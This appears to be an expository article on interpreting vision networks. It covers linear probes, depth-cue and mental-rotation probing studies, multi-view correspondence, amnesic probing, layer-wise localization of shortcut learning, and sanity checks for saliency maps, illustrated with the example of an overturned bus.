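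A program might detect an object that doesn't fit its scene by comparing a prediction from the object alone with one that includes the scene. Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, did this with objects pasted into COCO photographs. Their method ranked a misplaced object as more suspicious than a normal one 98% of the time, while ranking by low classifier confidence did so only 4.3% of the time. They conclude that confidence is unreliable, but the misplaced objects almost always had the higher confidence, so reversing the ranking would succeed about 96% of the time. The pasted objects may have been unusually clear or had visible edges, in which case the 98% could also depend partly on the pasting.

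## Reading a network's internal representations

A network that labels an overturned bus "snowplow" may have failed to extract the bus's shape from the picture, or it may have extracted the shape without using it. The label is the same in both cases, so researchers tell them apart by examining the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

### How a linear probe works

The usual tool is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. For example, we can use a probe to test in four steps whether a network's sixth layer contains information about whether a bus is upright.

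1. Freeze the network so that its weights can't change.
2. Run pictures of upright and overturned buses through it and record the sixth layer's activations. A vision transformer produces one list of numbers for each image patch, so average these into a single list $h$.
3. Train a linear classifier on most of the recorded lists. It learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that give the probability of "upright" as
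$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$
4. Test the classifier on pictures of buses that it did not train on.

If the classifier does well, a weighted sum of the layer's activations can recover the property. If it does badly, the layer may lack the information or may hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

The 2016 study found that probe accuracy kept rising with depth, but Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* that the final output is often not the best place to probe. They trained nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision models and 18 datasets. In models with 307 million parameters, probes at the best location were more accurate than probes of the final output by an average of 1.7 percentage points for DINOv3 and 4.4 for a vision transformer trained on labels. They chose each location by its test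 accuracy, so some of the gain is due to chance. However, as they corrupted the test images more heavily, the gain grew and the best layer moved earlier. A probe of the final layer alone may therefore miss information, particularly in unusual images.

### Depth cues

*DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) probed 20 models with a task for each of six cues that people use to judge distance. The table shows four of the models. Guessing would score about 50% on every task except the horizon and vanishing-point tasks. Tang and colleagues later trained a depth network on four of the six tasks to reduce its errors on rolled images.

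| Cue | Task | Depth Anything V2 | DINOv2 | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | Find the horizon in a tilted photograph | 83.7% | 79.1% | 71.4% | 27.6% |
| Light and shadow | Decide whether a shadow belongs to an object | 84.7% | 84.0% | 77.0% | 62.5% |
| Occlusion | Decide whether something partly hides an object | 81.0% | 79.9% | 77.8% | 58.4% |
| Perspective | Find the point where parallel lines meet | 96.9% | 94.5% | 89.6% | 58.4% |
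| Size | Decide which of two objects is really larger | 83.5% | 83.6% | 81.4% | 68.4% |
| Texture gradient | Decide which part of a textured surface is closer | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| Average | | 86.7% | 83.6% | 78.8% | 57.0% |

Depth Anything V2 came first, followed by DINOv2, DUSt3R (which reconstructs scenes from several views), iBOT (trained without labels) and the image generator Stable Diffusion. CLIP came last, below even ResNet-50. Danier and colleagues scored about 95% when they tried a sample of the tasks themselves. The ranking for texture gradient differed from those for the other cues. CroCo, another network trained on several views, came first at 92.4%.

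CLIP may have come last partly because Danier and colleagues used only the activations for image patches and left out the summary that many vision transformers compute for the whole image. A linear probe on CLIP's patch activations classified 0.59% of ImageNet photographs correctly, far below what CLIP can do with its summary.

The probes in the table are also small nonlinear networks, because linear probes did worse on every task. On the shadow task, a linear probe was close to chance even for DINOv2. A more powerful probe can extract information that a linear one misses, but it can also compute part of the answer itself, so these scores don't show that the models represent each cue explicitly.

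Models that scored well on DepthCues also tended to estimate depth well. This fits the idea that they use these cues, but a generally better model would do well on both anyway. To test the link more directly, Danier and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on the six tasks. A depth probe's accuracy on indoor scenes then fell from 87.8% to 87.1%. It rose to 88.5% only when the probe received both the old and the new activations, so the evidence that learning the cues improves depth estimation is weak.

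### Rotated objects, layer by layer

The best layer differed between cues. In DINOv2, it was the sixth for texture gradient, the ninth for shadows and occlusion, and the last, the twelfth, for the other three. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) probed every layer of four families of vision transformer for information about an object's rotation.

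Each test pair showed either the same object from two angles or an object and its mirror image, and the probe had to decide which. The objects were strings of characters, pieces of fruit on a table, and figures made of five to nine cubes. The researchers generated 20,000 pairs for each of seven versions of the task. The probe was again a small network, which reduced each picture's activations to 128 numbers and classified the pair from the differences between the two sets of numbers.

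When the camera moved around the block figures but stayed at the same height, every model did better than chance at some layer. Most did best in the early or middle layers and lost the ability towards the end. The results with fruit were similar. DINOv3, however, kept much of the information to the end. When the camera could move freely, only the largest DINOv3 succeeded, and only around layer 18.

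Mason and colleagues also rotated a block figure through a full circle and plotted the activations of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models. At layer 16 the points formed a ring that followed the angle of rotation, but at layer 3 they did not.

A network that learns to name objects may benefit from discarding their pose, which would explain why the family trained on labels did worst. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because that family also trained on far fewer images than DINOv2 (142 million) or DINOv3 (1.7 billion). Training without labels is not enough on its own, since a model that learned to fill in missing parts of images failed at every layer.

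"Lost" here means lost from the average over patches, which discards each patch's position. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) reports that another kind of geometric information, depth, by contrast becomes easier to predict towards the last layers of DINOv3. A network could fail this test and still recognise an overturned bus, because naming the bus doesn't require telling it from its mirror image.

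### Matching parts of an object across views

Recognising a bus from a new side is easier if its wheels and windows produce similar activations from both sides. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, tested this without training a probe. They stored the activations of patches from some views of an object, each with a label such as "sofa" or "background". To label each patch in a new view, they found the 30 most similar stored patches and combined their labels. They then divided the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover, and averaged this score over 15 categories and the background.

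| Model | Stored views at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° | Stored view at 0° only |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.481 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 |

DINOv3 did best in both conditions. Lilova and colleagues suggest that training models to match images with text weakens the consistency of local parts. SigLIP 2 and TIPS, which learned partly or wholly from text, fit this explanation, but CLIP also learned from text and did nearly as well as DINOv2. SigLIP 2 scored badly even when the stored views were close to the new ones, so the change of viewpoint doesn't explain most of its deficit.

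SigLIP 2 is nevertheless among the best models at naming ObjectNet's objects, so a model can evidently name objects well without matching their parts patch by patch. The new views were also at most 90 degrees away and came from videos of objects in their usual positions, so they don't test overturned objects.

### Information that a model has but does not use

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, Wang and colleagues tested three vision-language models on turntable photographs, asking whether an object had made a small, medium or large turn. They trained a linear probe on the last activations before the answer, which are also the input to the model's output layer. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), the probe scored 17 to 19 points higher than the models' answers. The activations therefore held information about the angle that the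 models did not fully use.

The probe had an advantage over the models because it was trained on this question and they were not. But it had to classify objects that were not in its training data. A similar probe of the models' image encoders did no better than chance when trained on random labels, so the probes were not simply fitting noise.

Some information may have no effect on the answer at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it can be left over from earlier processing. Suppose that a network's score for "school bus" is $u \cdot h$, while a probe reads the bus's roll from $v \cdot h$, where $v$ has length one. We can remove what the probe reads by replacing $h$ with

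$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The probe now fails because $v \cdot h' = 0$. But if $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, then $u \cdot h' = u \cdot h$, so the network's answer stays the same.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses this kind of removal to test language models. According to *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), performance should fall after the removal, fall further than after removing the same amount of random information, and recover when the researchers restore the information. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that the accuracy of ordinary probes did not correlate with a property's importance to the task.

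Removing directions from a model's activations can also give an unclear result. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe found spatial information in the model BAGEL, but removing even 16 directions had no effect specific to spatial tasks. The information seems to be mixed with whatever the model needs for other tasks.

Researchers can also copy activations from one picture to another. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) did this with the activations for dots on a chart inside an image encoder, then ran the rest of the model on the altered activations. For the bus, we could copy the part of the activations that a probe identifies as the upright outline from a picture of an upright bus to one of the overturned bus. If the label changed from "snowplow" to "school bus", and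 an equally large random change had no such effect, the network must have been using that information.

### Training each layer on clean or skewed images

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, varied the data that each layer learned from. In one experiment, they added a clearly visible handwritten digit to the corner of every CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit was random in the clean training set, but in the skewed set it almost always indicated the object's class. ResNet-18 misclassified 4.3% of clean test images after training on the clean set and 25.3% after training on the skewed set.

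To find out which layers were responsible, they divided the network into six blocks and trained hybrids, in which the early blocks learned from one set and the later blocks from the other. Let $E_{CS}$ be the error rate on clean test images when the early blocks learned from clean images and the later ones from skewed images, and similarly for the other combinations. Then

$$\text{encoding} = E_{SS} - E_{CS}, \qquad \text{forgetting} = E_{SC} - E_{CC}$$

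Encoding measures how much the early blocks make the rest of the network rely on the digit. Forgetting measures how much harm remains when the later blocks learn from clean images. Tsoy and Konstantinov moved the boundary between early and later blocks one block at a time to calculate how much each block adds. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 as shares of the total increase in errors.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
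|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the digit | 2% | 11% | 26% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Forgetting the object | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 19% | 76% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the misleading cue and deep layers mostly forget the intended one. "Shallow" is a loose term, since the fourth block contributes the largest share of the encoding here. In a test with faces, where hair colour was correlated with gender, the fifth block contributed about 60%.

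"Forgetting" is also a misleading name for what happens in the last block, which is only the final linear layer. The 76% means that training this layer on clean images, on top of features from skewed training, would reduce the error rate from 25.3% to about 9%. Most of the information about the object was therefore still in the features, and the final layer gave it too little weight. Across all the datasets and networks in the main comparison, this layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting. Similarly, Cutler and colleagues found that retraining only the final layer was enough to make a network name shapes well.

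These experiments show an effect on the network's answers, which a probe can't do. But they require training the network many times, and none of them involved an unusual pose.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly drove a decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient

$$M(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $S$ is the score for a category and $x$ is the image, so it highlights pixels where a small change would alter the score most. Grad-CAM, another common method, uses gradients at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map.

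In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A useful map should change in both tests. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, produced almost the same map with random weights. With some other methods, a bird's outline remained visible even though the network could no longer recognise anything. Several maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that isn't learned.

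*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that sanity-check results depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed the test when pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. A map of a single object on a plain background may look right for any network, because there is nothing else to highlight.

Even a method that passes these checks can miss the cause of an error. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training images, and it often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, because it can't mark a patch that isn't in the picture. The same problem would arise with an overturned bus if the network failed because the upright outline was missing. If a map highlights the whole bus, we can't tell whether the network used its outline,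 its windows or its paint.

Saliency maps are more useful for cues that are visible in the test images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages maps over parts of many images and finds shortcuts that hardly affect accuracy. But *Feature salience* (2026) argues that maps tend to highlight conspicuous features whether or not those features help with the task, so a highlighted watermark doesn't prove that the model uses it as a shortcut.

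A more direct test is to change the highlighted region and see whether the answer changes. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) search for regions whose removal turns one label into another, such as "goose" into "coot", then train the network on images with those regions removed. The change in label shows that the answer depended on the region, but removing part of a picture also makes it look unnatural, which could cause errors by itself. Adding cues as well as removing them helps to rule this out. Van Dijk and de Croon did both when they removed the dark edge under a car and painted a shadow under a fridge.
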